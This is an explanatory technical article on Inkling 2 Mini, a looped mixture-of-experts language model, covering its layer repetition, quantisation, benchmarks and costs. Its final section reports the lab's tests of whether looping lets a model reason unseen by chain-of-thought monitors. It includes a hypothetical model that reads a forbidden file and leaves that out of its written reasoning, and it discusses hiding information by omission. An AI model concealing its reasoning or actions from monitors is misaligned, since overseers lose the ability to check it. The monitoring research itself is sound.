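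The two methods give very different estimates for a model like Inkling 2 Mini, whose loop doubles its effective depth from 24 to 48 layers. If repeated layers counted as new ones, the loop would make the no-CoT time horizon about six times as long. If the loop is instead equivalent to having 1.3 to 1.7 times as many weights, the horizon would grow by only 14% to 29%. Neither estimate comes from a looped model, but Thinking Machines Lab later tested the effect on its own looped model.

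## November 2026: how Inkling 2 Mini repeats its middle layers

Constantin reports that Inkling 2 Mini's 24 layers form four groups of six. Each token goes through the first and last groups once and the two middle groups three times, for a total of 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layer runs. Raschka numbers the repeated layers 7 to 18. Unsloth, which develops a tool for training and running open models, numbers them 6 to 17 in its *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* because it counts from zero.

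### One token, three passes

Suppose the model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and must choose the next word. The embedding turns "cabinet" into a hidden state, and layers 1 to 6 update it as they would in any transformer. Layers 7 to 18 then run three times, with layer 18's output going back into layer 7 after the first and second passes. After the third pass, the output goes to layer 19. Layers 19 to 24 each run once, and the output step then scores the vocabulary. Choosing one word therefore takes 48 layer runs.

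This account assumes that the two middle groups repeat together, as one loop of 12 layers. The model could instead run layers 7 to 12 three times and then layers 13 to 18 three times. That would also take 48 layer runs and the same amount of arithmetic, but layer 7 would never receive layer 18's output for the token. Constantin's wording fits either order, but the other descriptions point to a single loop. According to Hugging Face's launch post, as quoted in らぼまる's *Thinking Machines Lab、Inkling 2 Miniを公開* (2026), a Japanese news item, "the 12 middle layers run three times in a loop". Raschka, Unsloth and TrustList also treat the 12 layers as one block, so the order is close to settled.

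According to TrustList's summary of the model card, each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, but the summary doesn't specify whether the router chooses again on each pass. It probably does, because a router is part of its layer, and running the whole layer again means scoring the experts again with a changed hidden state. A designer could instead save the first choice and reuse it. Even a fresh choice may not bring in many new experts, because a router with the same weights tends to pick nearly the same ones every time. To prevent this expert-selection collapse, He and colleagues gave each pass its own router.

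### The message gates

Many looped models feed the original input back in on every pass, so that the result stays tied to the text. Inkling 2 Mini may do this too. According to Unsloth, its looped layers contain "message gates" and produce a "message residual". A gate usually controls how much of a signal gets through, and a residual is something a layer adds to the hidden state. Judging by these names, the loop seems to add a controlled amount of an extra signal to the state. That signal could be the output of layer 6, which would make the design similar to Huginn's, or it could come from the previous pass. Unsloth doesn't explain what the message contains, and the names aren't enough to tell whether the input goes in again.

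The gates are essential to the model. Unsloth found that when standard software rounded them to four bits, along with some of the model's other weights but not its experts, fine-tuning started with a much higher loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss was 3.4 to 3.9 instead of 0.4 to 1.2, which corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 30 to 49 instead of 1.5 to 3.3. Keeping one of the gates' matrices at higher precision fixed the problem.

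Other parts of the model tolerate rounding much better. Unsloth's *Run Locally Guide* for Inkling 2 Mini describes an 8.5-gigabyte, two-bit version whose most likely next token matches the full-precision model's 90.6% of the time. The gates may be more sensitive because they act inside the loop, where an error on one pass affects the next. But the other looped weights act there too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

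### The KV cache

The documents don't specify how Inkling 2 Mini handles its KV cache. Raschka points out that passes can share weights without sharing a cache, and calculates how much memory separate caches need in Ouro's larger model. Ouro's released code keeps keys and values for each of 48 layers on each of four passes. A key or a value takes 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers at two bytes each, so one token needs 4 × 48 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 1.57 megabytes. A million tokens would need about 1.6 terabytes.

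Inkling 2 Mini accepts texts of that length, so its developers must have had a strong reason to keep the cache small. Unsloth's guide mentions one of their measures, a sliding window. A layer with a sliding window attends only to a recent stretch of text, so its cache stops growing once the window is full. Extra passes add little to the cache in those layers. In layers that attend to the whole text, storing separate sets for three passes would still triple the cache.

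The cache also affects how long hidden reasoning can get. If early passes read what later passes stored for previous tokens, the longest hidden chain can grow with every token, as Baert argued in September. So 48 layer runs is a reliable count of the work on one token, but not necessarily a limit on hidden computation across many tokens.

### Why depth doubles but weight use does not

The loop doubles the number of layer runs from 24 to 48. The lab's count of weight activations rises only about 1.6 times, from 3.4 billion to 5.4 billion, because a substantial part of the model lies outside the layers.

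According to TrustList, each extra pass adds about a billion weight activations. That must be roughly what one run through the 12 middle layers uses. If the other 12 layers are the same size, they use another billion. This accounts for 2 billion of the 3.4 billion active parameters and leaves 1.4 billion for everything else, such as the embedding, the output step and the part that processes images. On these assumptions, the count looks like this:

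| Part of the model | Active parameters (billions) | Times run | Weight activations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–6 and 19–24 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Layers 7–18 | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Everything outside the layers | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 3.4 | | 5.4 |

The layers' share doubles from 2 billion to 4 billion, while the 1.4 billion outside them stays the same. The total therefore rises from 3.4 billion to 5.4 billion, a factor of about 1.6.

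Artificial Analysis counts 3.1 billion unique weights per text token, 0.3 billion fewer than the lab. The image-processing part probably explains the gap, since a text token doesn't need it. Unsloth distributes that part as a separate file of 639 megabytes, which at two bytes per weight comes to about 0.32 billion weights. If this explanation is right, a text token has about 5.1 billion weight activations, and Artificial Analysis's estimates of computation, which use 5.4 billion, are about 6% too high for text.

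The same figures give a rough idea of what is inside a layer. Subtracting the 1.4 billion from the total of 26.4 billion leaves 25 billion weights, or about 1,040 million for each of the 24 layers. One run of a layer uses only about 83 million of these. It uses a sixteenth of the routed experts' weights (8 of 128) and all of the rest, so if E stands for the experts' weights and A for the others, in millions:

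E + A = 1,040

E/16 + A = 83

The solution is about 1,020 million weights in experts and 20 million in attention and other parts. Across the whole model, experts then hold about 24.5 billion of the 26.4 billion weights, or 93%.

This estimate also shows that a token may use more than 3.4 billion distinct weights. On one pass, it uses about 0.77 billion expert weights in layers 7 to 18. If the routers chose entirely different experts on the second and third passes, the token would use another 1.5 billion distinct weights, for a total of about 4.9 billion. The lab's figure of 3.4 billion is correct for a single pass, or for three passes that use the same experts. The number of weight activations is 5.4 billion whether or not the experts change between passes, because it counts every use.

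Sharing weights saves less memory during training, because software normally stores the intermediate results of all three passes. Unsloth saves about a gigabyte by recomputing the message residual when it is needed. During fine-tuning, a change to a looped layer affects all three passes, while a change to a layer that runs once, such as layer 3 or layer 22, affects only that run.

### The version without loops

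Thinking Machines Lab compared the looped model with an unlooped version. Constantin reports that the unlooped version took 7.5% less computation to train but needed 140% more at run time to match the looped model's performance. Constantin doesn't name the test on which they matched, or say how many weights the unlooped version had or how much text it was trained on.

The unlooped version presumably had the same 24 layers and ran each once. If so, it would use 3.4 billion weight activations per token, 37% fewer than the looped model's 5.4 billion. To use 2.4 times as much computation in total, it would have to generate 2.4 × 5.4 / 3.4 = 3.8 times as many tokens. This would fit the lab's claim that looping lets the model reach the right answer in fewer tokens. It would also mean that the 140% figure depends on how many tokens a model generates, so the advantage could be much smaller on tasks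 with short answers.

The unlooped version may instead have been larger and written answers of about the same length. It would then need around 13 billion weight activations per token. Training it on the same text would cost more than twice as much as training the looped version, so the lower training cost makes this unlikely.

The 7.5% saving in training computation is harder to explain. If the two versions had the same layers and were trained on the same text, the unlooped one should have needed 37% less computation. The lab may have added the loop late. If looped training took up about a fifth of the total computation, removing the loop would save 37% of that fifth, or about 7.5%. McLeish and colleagues had shown that a developer can convert a model partway through its training. The unlooped version might also have been trained on more text, or used more computation in reinforcement learning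 because its answers were longer. These explanations would lead to different conclusions about how efficiently a looped model learns, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which is right.

Leaving out the loop saves 7.5% of the training computation but adds 140% to the computation at run time. The loop makes up for its extra training computation once running the looped model has used about 5% as much computation as training it did (0.075 / 1.4). For an open-weight model, the lab supplies the extra training computation and the model's users get most of the savings.

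The saving in *SMELT* was in computation during training, not at run time, so the lab's 140% is not a much larger version of the same saving.

### Fewer experts, a larger teacher and smaller numbers

Inkling 2 Mini differs from other models of its size in other ways besides looping. Constantin reports that the lab cut two thirds of the model's experts during training. Each layer now has 128 experts, so if the lab cut the same number from every layer, each would have had 384 before. By the estimate above, the full model would have held about 75 billion weights. Cutting experts saves a lot of memory but doesn't have to change the computation per token, as long as the router still picks eight.

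Removing experts damages the model because they hold most of its weights and therefore much of its knowledge. The remaining experts also have to process tokens that the router used to send to the removed ones. The lab repaired the damage by retraining the model on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model. That is more text than Huginn's developers used for its entire training, and nearly 40 times the 26 billion tokens of web text that McLeish and colleagues used to repair their looped TinyLlama.

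Distillation is training a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher can write text for the student to imitate. It can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that actually came next. Constantin's description fits either method. Either way, some of Inkling 2 Mini's ability may come from its teacher, whether or not it has a loop.

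The third change is in how the model stores its numbers. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of the weights in NVFP4, a four-bit format from the chipmaker Nvidia, and the last four layers in MXFP8, an eight-bit format. Four bits allow only 16 codes, which in NVFP4 stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 16 weights shares a scale that multiplies these values. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.027 becomes 0.03, the nearest available value. MXFP8 has many more values, and each block of 32 weights shares a scale.

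Developers often train a model at higher precision and round its weights afterwards, which introduces errors that were not present during training. Training in four bits from the start avoids this because the weights adjust to the format during training. That may be especially useful in a loop, where each pass would otherwise add the same rounding errors again. The four layers in MXFP8 all come after the loop, so the repeated layers use the coarser four-bit format.

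These formats account for the model's size of about 20 gigabytes. Including the scales, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight and MXFP8 takes 8.25. Hugging Face describes both as formats for the expert weights. The experts in the first 20 layers would then need about 11.5 gigabytes and those in the last four about 4.2. At two bytes each, the remaining 1.9 billion weights would need 3.8 gigabytes, bringing the total to 19.5 gigabytes.

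The same method gives an idea of how much each change helps the model fit on a laptop. At two bytes per weight, Inkling 2 Mini would need 53 gigabytes, so the number formats save about 33. With all its original experts, it would need about 51 gigabytes in the present formats, so cutting experts saves about 31. Replacing the loop with separate layers would add at most 20 gigabytes, so the loop saves less memory than either of the other two changes.

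A benchmark win over another company's unlooped model can't show what the loop contributes, because the teacher, the training text and the number of experts also differ. The lab's unlooped version could be a fairer comparison if it went through the same cuts and retraining, but Constantin's account doesn't establish that it did. The variable-loop model keeps the same weights while the user changes the number of passes. This allows cleaner comparisons between loop depths, which is why the lab used it in its monitoring experiments. Even then, a low score with one pass may be partly due to a lack of training at that setting, as it was in Huginn.

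### What the design takes from earlier models

Inkling 2 Mini's layout is closest to Huginn's. Both models repeat the middle half of their layers and run the rest once. Raschka describes two other models with a repeated middle: Dory1.0 4B, and GLM-5.4 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table compares them with Ouro and Nanbeige, which repeat every layer:

| Model | Stored layers | Repeated layers | Passes | Layer runs |
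|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | middle 4 | chosen by the user | 132 with 32 passes |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | all | up to 4 | 192 with 4 passes |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | all | 2 | 44 |
| Dory1.0 4B | 36 | middle 20 | 2 by default | 56 |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | middle 28 | 2 | 106 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | middle 12 | 3 | 48 |

Looping doubles Inkling 2 Mini's depth, compared with increases of 36% for GLM-5.4 and 56% for Dory. Even without looping, GLM-5.4's 78 stored layers would make it deeper than Inkling 2 Mini, which runs 48 layers, counting repeats.

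Inkling 2 Mini takes its fixed number of passes from the simpler designs, so unlike the Universal Transformer and Ouro, it can't stop early to save computation on easy tokens. Ouro may not save any in practice either. Raschka found that its released code computes all the passes before selecting one, so lowering the stopping threshold changes the output but not the amount of computation. A fixed count suits the fast software used in reinforcement learning. Ouro's developers had trouble with that software when they let the number of passes vary.

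Three passes is a less common choice, since Nanbeige's developers and *SMELT* both settled on two. He et al. got further gains from a third and fourth pass, but only when they kept the hidden state from growing and gave each pass its own router. Inkling 2 Mini's message gates may have a similar stabilising effect, though their name is weak evidence for it.

How Dory keeps the loop tied to the input text is better documented. Before each pass, it adds the output of its first eight layers to the current state and rescales the result to a standard length. Huginn combines the two with a learned matrix, while Ouro passes on only the state. If the message gates carry the output of layer 6, Inkling 2 Mini resembles Dory and Huginn here. If they carry something from the previous pass, it has a mechanism that none of the three shares.

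Users can adjust the variable-loop model's depth by changing its number of passes, as they can with Huginn and Dory but not with Inkling 2 Mini. Thinking Machines Lab trained the variable-loop model with up to five passes and tested it with up to ten.

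## What the extra passes do for accuracy, length of answers and speed

The lab claims that looping reaches the right answer in fewer tokens. This fits the results better when the variable-loop model is compared with itself at different numbers of passes, which shows the effect of the loop, than when Inkling 2 Mini is compared with other companies' models, which shows how good the finished product is. Inkling 2 Mini writes more than its closest rival for the same score, although it needs much less computation.

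### The same weights with more passes

Thinking Machines Lab reports that the variable-loop model got better at working with long texts as the number of passes rose, but no better at recalling facts. The long-text tests were GraphWalks BFS and MRCR v2. In GraphWalks, a list of links between nodes fills the prompt, and the model must find the nodes that lie a given number of steps from a starting point. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as three requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model must reproduce its reply to a particular one, such as the second.

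*What Does It Mean for a Model to 'Think'?* (Wang, 2026) describes GraphWalks as a recursive task that suits looping. Suppose a problem lists the links C→D, A→B and B→C and asks for the node three steps from A. Attention can look up where A leads, but it can't look up where B leads until the model has found B. Each step therefore requires running at least one more layer, and extra passes let the model follow more links before it writes the next token. The model can also write down the nodes it has found so far, which makes the extra passes less necessary.

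MRCR has fewer steps that depend on each other. The model has to find the matching requests, put them in order and copy the right reply. Extra passes might help by letting attention search the text again once the hidden state better represents what to look for, though the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

The lab tested factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, which ask short questions about facts, and with SimpleVQA and WorldVQA, which ask such questions about pictures. None of the four scores improved with more passes. This agrees with the Ouro team's finding that repeating layers doesn't increase how much the weights can store. Inkling 2 Mini scores about the same on AA-Omniscience as other models its size.

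The flat factual scores also suggest that the long-text gains come from useful work in the later passes. Huginn did badly on nearly everything with one pass, including science facts, because it had almost never made so few passes in training. If low settings had damaged the variable-loop model in this way, extra passes should have raised its factual scores as well. This argument would be weaker if the factual scores were already so low that damage could hardly reduce them, which is common when small models take such tests.

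More passes also made the model's chain of thought shorter. The model may do some steps inside the loop that it would otherwise have written down, or it may make fewer mistakes and use fewer tokens correcting them. Only the first would hide reasoning from someone monitoring the chain of thought.

A shorter chain of thought doesn't automatically save computation, because each extra pass makes every token cost more. The last column below gives the output length at which the total computation would be the same as with one pass:

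| Passes | Weight activations per token (billions) | Break-even length, compared with one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 100% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 77% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 63% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 53% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 46% |
| 10 | 12.4 | 27% |

With three passes, the loop saves computation only if the model writes at least 37% less than it would with one. In the lab's comparison, an unlooped version needed 140% more computation at run time, which suggests that the loop can do much better than break even. Going from three passes to five would require cutting the output by another 27% to break even. Users might still accept the extra computation in return for better answers, which the model did give on long texts.

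### Scores against other models

Thinking Machines Lab's main claim for Inkling 2 Mini is about agentic coding, in which a model works on a programming task by running commands and editing files. The model completed 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1 and got 46.5% on the Vals Index v2.2, a combined score from the testing company Vals AI. The lab says both results are the best among open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion weights. Constantin cites the lab's reported score of 77.9% on a hard set of 51 tasks from SWE-bench Pro v2.

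The closest competitor is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. It is a dense model, meaning that it has no experts to choose between and uses all 27 billion weights on every token. Cornelißen (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini: Coding-Modell für den Laptop*, an article on the German site KIberblick, gives these scores from the lab's comparison:

| Benchmark | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 79.2% | 77.8% |
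| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| Terminal Bench v2.1 (work at a command line) | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| MCP Atlas (using outside tools) | 82.7% | 77.3% |

The lab acknowledges that Qwen is also better at long chats with many turns and at instructions with many conditions. On the relevant tests, Inkling 2 Mini scored 50.0% (MultiChallenge) and 33.4% (ComplexConstraints v1.1), according to Schock (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini: Offenes KI-Modell läuft auf dem Laptop*. Extra passes help the variable-loop model with long texts, but finding a passage in a long text is a different skill from following instructions given many turns earlier, and training on conversations may matter more for the second.

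Inkling 2 Mini leads on 32 of 48 benchmarks against Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Hugging Face's launch post, as quoted by らぼまる. Some of its best results come from tests that let it look things up. It scored 79.0% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The lab presents search and tools as the way to make up for the model's limited knowledge of facts.

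On PMPP-Hard, which tests how well a model speeds up low-level code for graphics chips, Inkling 2 Mini comes close to Inkling 2 Small, which has more than twenty times as many weights. But Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, compared with 31 for Inkling 2 Small.

Several of the leads over Qwen are small. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a lead of 1.4 points is a difference of seven tasks. The hard set from SWE-bench Pro v2 has only 51 tasks, so each one changes the score by about 2 points. A score of 77.9% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck in each attempt, but the score still depends on which 51 tasks are in the set. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the score,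 could be as high as 6 points.

The lab also warns beneath its coding charts that evaluation setups vary by model. An agent's score depends on the software that connects the model to its tools, the number of attempts and how long the model may work on a task. Aleinikov (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers*, notes that Inkling 2 Mini's SWE-bench Verified score comes from a version of the test with only a command line. A lead of one or two points could disappear under a different setup. The leads of 5 or 6 points on DeepSWE and MCP Atlas are harder to dismiss, but they can't be credited to the loop, because Inkling 2 Mini also had a larger model as its teacher.

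### More tokens than Qwen, but less computation

Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and gave Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B the same Intelligence Index score, with Qwen at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more to get there:

| Average per task | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score (overall) | 20 | 20 |
| Output tokens | 152,000 | 110,000 |
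| Cost | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Time | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |

The lab's claim about fewer tokens could still be true if it is about what looping does to a given model. The variable-loop model wrote less with more passes, and Inkling 2 Mini might have written far more than 152,000 tokens without its loop. How much a model writes also depends on its training and reasoning setting, and both differ between Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen. But if the claim means that Inkling 2 Mini writes less than other models of similar ability, it is wrong about Qwen. Inkling 2 Mini wrote only about 4% less than Nanbeige4.3-33B, which has the same index score and averaged 158,000 tokens.

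Inkling 2 Mini can write more than Qwen and still compute less because it uses 5.4 billion weight activations per token, a fifth of Qwen's 27 billion. It would have to write five times as much as Qwen, or 550,000 tokens per task, to need as much computation. This advantage comes from the Mixture-of-Experts design, and the loop reduces it.

Artificial Analysis estimates computation by multiplying active parameters by tokens, and reports that Inkling 2 Mini used about 2.8 times less than Qwen. Its published figures give a larger difference:

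27 billion × 110,000 / (5.4 billion × 152,000) ≈ 3.6

Rounding can't account for the gap between 2.8 and 3.6. The same multiplication for Nanbeige4.3-33B gives a ratio of about 6.4, if the model uses all 33 billion of its weights on each token, but Artificial Analysis reports about 5. Both calculated ratios are too high by a similar proportion, so the discrepancy may come from the figure for Inkling 2 Mini, which would have to be nearly 30% higher to produce the published ratios.

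The article doesn't explain the gap. Artificial Analysis may have used a different token count for this measure. It could also have counted the tokens that the models read, but that would explain the gap only if Inkling 2 Mini read much more than Qwen, because equal reading would push the ratio up towards 5. Counting only the weights that text needs (about 5.1 billion activations per token, according to the previous section) would also widen the gap. The safest conclusion is that Inkling 2 Mini used roughly a third of Qwen's computation.

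The sixfold difference in cost depends mainly on what each provider charges for input and how often it can reuse its cache. Thinking Machines Lab charges $0.50 per million output tokens, so 152,000 of them cost about 8 cents. The other 51 cents must have paid for input, at $0.15 per million new tokens or $0.015 per million cached tokens. That is enough for 3.4 million new tokens or 34 million cached ones. Such large numbers are plausible for an agent, which usually sends the whole conversation back to the model after every action.

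A lower price per token also doesn't make Inkling 2 Mini the cheapest option. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, scored 28 on the same index at its highest setting and cost $0.15 per task. Inkling 2 Mini's advantage over Luna is that people can download it and run it on their own machines.

The difference in time partly reflects the servers the models ran on. If the models had spent all their time generating tokens one after another, Inkling 2 Mini would have averaged about 280 tokens a second and Qwen about 48. This nearly sixfold difference is somewhat larger than the fivefold difference in computation per token. The hardware and the number of other customers on each server could easily explain the extra gap.

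### How fast it can run on a laptop

A laptop is much slower than these servers. The one in the lab's speed estimates moves 614 gigabytes a second and writes for one user. With two-byte weights, Inkling 2 Mini has to read 10.8 gigabytes for each token, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second. Qwen reads all 27 billion weights, or 54 gigabytes, so its limit is about 11 tokens a second. Without the repeated reads, Inkling 2 Mini's limit would be about 90, so the loop lowers its maximum speed by more than a third. Since time on the laptop is proportional to weight activations, the break-even lengths in the first table also apply to waiting time.

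At these limits, Inkling 2 Mini would take about 44 minutes to write the 152,000 tokens it uses on an average Artificial Analysis task, and Qwen would take 2 hours and 41 minutes to write its 110,000. Actual speeds are lower. Aleinikov gives 20 to 27 tokens a second for Inkling 2 Mini on Macs with at least 32 gigabytes of memory, so the same task would take between one and a half and just over two hours. Aleinikov compiled the figures from documentation and other people's tests, and they cover a range of Macs, many of which presumably have slower memory than the machine in the lab's calculation.

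Assuming two-byte weights makes Inkling 2 Mini's speed limit too low, because the released version stores its experts in smaller formats, as Hugging Face describes. Based on the rough earlier estimate of what each layer contains, and counting repeats, the model would read about 1.8 gigabytes per token for the experts and at most 4.7 for everything else, or about 6.5 in total. That raises the limit to about 94 tokens a second, slightly above what the model would reach with two-byte weights and no extra reads.

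Storing Qwen's weights in fewer bits would speed it up too. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would read about 15 gigabytes per token and could reach about 40 tokens a second. Inkling 2 Mini would then be a little over twice as fast as Qwen, down from five times. Users could widen that gap again somewhat by also rounding Inkling's attention weights and other parts outside the experts, but Unsloth found that at least one of those parts, the message gates, works poorly when rounded.

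The calculation also leaves out other work. The machine must read the KV cache for every token, which takes longer as the text grows in layers that attend to the whole text. If the passes keep separate caches, the loop adds to this reading too. Arithmetic and choosing the experts also take time. Before writing an answer, the model must process the prompt. The machine handles many prompt tokens at once and can use each weight it reads for all of them, so arithmetic matters more relative to memory at this stage. The loop raises the arithmetic for each prompt token by about 60%, and a shorter answer does not reduce this work.

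The calculation ignores DSpark, a small extra network in the released model that guesses upcoming tokens. According to Aleinikov, it proposes seven at a time. The main model then checks the guesses together and keeps those before the first one it rejects. When the guesses are good, one round of reading weights produces several tokens.

A dense model reads the same weights whether it processes one token or eight, so each correct guess adds a token in almost no extra time. In Inkling 2 Mini, different tokens may need different experts. If each token chose its 8 of 128 experts at random, eight tokens together would use about 40% of the experts in each layer, compared with 6% for one token. The machine would then read about four times as many weights as for one token, and DSpark would save time only if each check produced more than four tokens on average. In practice, neighbouring tokens often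 share experts, which would lower this threshold.

Serving several people at once has the same effect. A server can process one token for each person in a single round, but together those tokens use many more experts. Under the same assumption of random choices, Inkling 2 Mini would read as many weights per round as Qwen with about 11 users, and more beyond that, because the server must read the looped experts again on every pass. The lab's fivefold advantage in memory traffic therefore applies only to a single user. With enough users, arithmetic replaces memory traffic as the main limit, and Inkling 2 Mini again needs only a fifth as much arithmetic per token as Qwen.

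## Whether a looped model can still be monitored: the lab's tests

Thinking Machines Lab could come close to isolating the effect of looping by using its own variable-loop model, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could isolate it in Astra. The lab's study covers the model's ability without written reasoning, its chain of thought, its behaviour as an agent, and its internal workings. The lab found that extra passes more than doubled the length of task the model could complete without writing out its reasoning. However, the chain of thought stayed legible, and the model showed no upward trend on tests of sabotage.

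### One set of weights at several depths

With the variable-loop model, the lab could change the number of passes and keep everything else the same. To test the loop in Inkling 2 Mini itself, it would have had to compare that model with a separately trained one, and any difference between the two could have come from the training.

Local Model Watch's figures for the variable-loop model's size and layout match those of Inkling 2 Mini. The variable-loop model was trained with up to five passes. Its effective depth is 24 layers with one pass, 48 with three and 72 with five. The lab also ran it with ten passes, for an effective depth of 132.

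The model's card gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 0.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 56.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research, without context management) | 29.4 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| MCP Atlas (using outside tools) | 70.0 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
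| JobBench (knowledge work) | 22.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | 63.6 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
| OmniDocBench v1.6 (reading documents) | 86.6 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 92.8 |

With three passes, the variable-loop model codes about as well as Inkling 2 Mini, but it scores 10 points lower on BrowseComp and 14 points higher on JobBench. The two models have different weights, so findings about one apply only roughly to the other.

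With one pass, the model fails almost completely on DeepSWE but keeps most of its ability on MMMU Pro and OmniDocBench. A modest loss of accuracy per step could explain the failure on DeepSWE, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row. If a task takes 50 actions and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each action right 98.5% of the time completes 47% of such tasks, while one that gets each right 91% of the time completes fewer than 1%.

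Some of that loss may come from too little training with a single pass, as in Huginn. If so, comparisons that start from one pass exaggerate what looping adds. Starting from three passes avoids this problem, but the effects are much smaller. On twelve of the card's tests, the average score rose by 23 points from one pass to three, and by less than one point from three to five.

### From 16 seconds to 37

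The lab's measure of unwritten reasoning is the no-CoT time horizon. It adapts a method that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, made popular in 2025 for longer tasks on which models may reason in writing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Researchers collect problems and estimate how long a person needs to solve each one.
2. They make the model answer immediately, without written reasoning.
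3. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

The curve normally has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person t seconds, and a and b are fitted constants. The chance is 50% when a = b log₂ t, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) seconds. If a is 5 and b is 1, the horizon is 32 seconds. Success falls off gradually around that point, and the same model would solve about 73% of the problems that take a person 16 seconds and 27% of those that take 64 seconds. The horizon is in terms of the person's time, and the model itself may take a fraction of a second.

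The variable-loop model's horizon was 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three, an increase of 2.3 times.

The increase falls between the two forecasts based on the September figures in *Tentative claim*, which were about sixfold and 14% to 29%. Under the post's rule that each doubling of the horizon takes 4.2 times as many weights, an ordinary model would need nearly six times as many weights for the same increase. So the loop improved unwritten reasoning more than the lower forecast predicted, unless much of the gain comes from the one-pass setting being badly trained.

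Thirty-seven seconds is short, about as long as a person might need to multiply two two-digit numbers on paper. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for Astra, about 30 minutes on mathematics problems, is nearly 50 times as long. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different problems and Astra may have seen some of its problems in training, but the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

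Looping alone could not close the gap either. If every tripling of the number of passes multiplied the horizon by 2.3, the variable-loop model would need nearly 500 passes to reach 30 minutes. Looped models have generally stopped improving long before that. Most of Astra's lead probably comes from its size and training.

How much looping would lengthen a large model's horizon depends on whether it multiplies the horizon or adds a fixed amount to it. For an ordinary model with a horizon of 13 minutes, multiplying by 2.3 would give 30 minutes, a serious loss for anyone who relies on reading the chain of thought, while adding 21 seconds would hardly matter. Two measurements on one small model fit both possibilities, and running the same test on looped models of several sizes would help show which is right.

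### Better serial reasoning out to ten passes

The variable-loop model also kept improving on a serial reasoning benchmark up to ten passes, twice its training maximum. Ouro had lost accuracy beyond the four passes used in its training, while the converted TinyLlama, trained with a random number of passes, still worked well far beyond its training average. The lab's result fits this pattern if the lab also varied the number of passes during training, as the phrase "up to five" suggests.

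The model's general ability had nearly levelled off by then, with coding scores barely changing between three passes and five. The later passes therefore seem to help mainly with problems that require long chains of dependent steps. Those problems matter most for monitoring, because a model with more serial ability can leave more steps unwritten. A developer who chose the number of passes from general benchmarks alone could miss an increase in this ability.

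Anyone who downloads the weights can make the same adjustment without further training. The number of passes is the "dial" that critics of Astra worried about, and in this model it works beyond the range used in training.

Even with ten passes, the model is not unusually deep. If each layer run takes 82 serial operations, as in the earlier example of Redwood Research's formula, 132 layer runs take about 10,800 operations between one written token and the next. That is well below the figure of about 17,000 for the deepest open-weight model Redwood found, unless a shared KV cache removes the limit.

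### What a legible chain of thought shows

The lab reports that with more passes, the model's chain of thought became shorter but stayed legible. The lab saw no drift into private shorthand or disconnected fragments, which critics of looping had feared might happen once a model could do more of the work internally.

A monitor needs the chain of thought to be readable and to include the relevant evidence. Suppose a model finds the answer to a mathematics problem in a file it should not have opened, then writes out a readable derivation that doesn't mention the file. Shortening the chain of thought could remove evidence like this, or only repetition and false starts. To tell which, testers can give the chain of thought to a monitor and ask about something they already know the model did. If the monitor's success rate falls as the number of passes rises, the missing text contained useful evidence.

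Ten days before the release of Inkling 2 Mini, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the same problem with two indirect measures: how capable a model is without a chain of thought, and how well it can deliberately shape its chain of thought, called controllability. OpenAI found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect, but based on them it expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

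Thinking Machines Lab's time horizon is a measure of the first kind, and its rise from 16 to 37 seconds is consistent with OpenAI's finding about architecture. Legibility is little evidence of how well a model can control its chain of thought, because a model with complete control could keep the text perfectly readable while hiding information by leaving it out.

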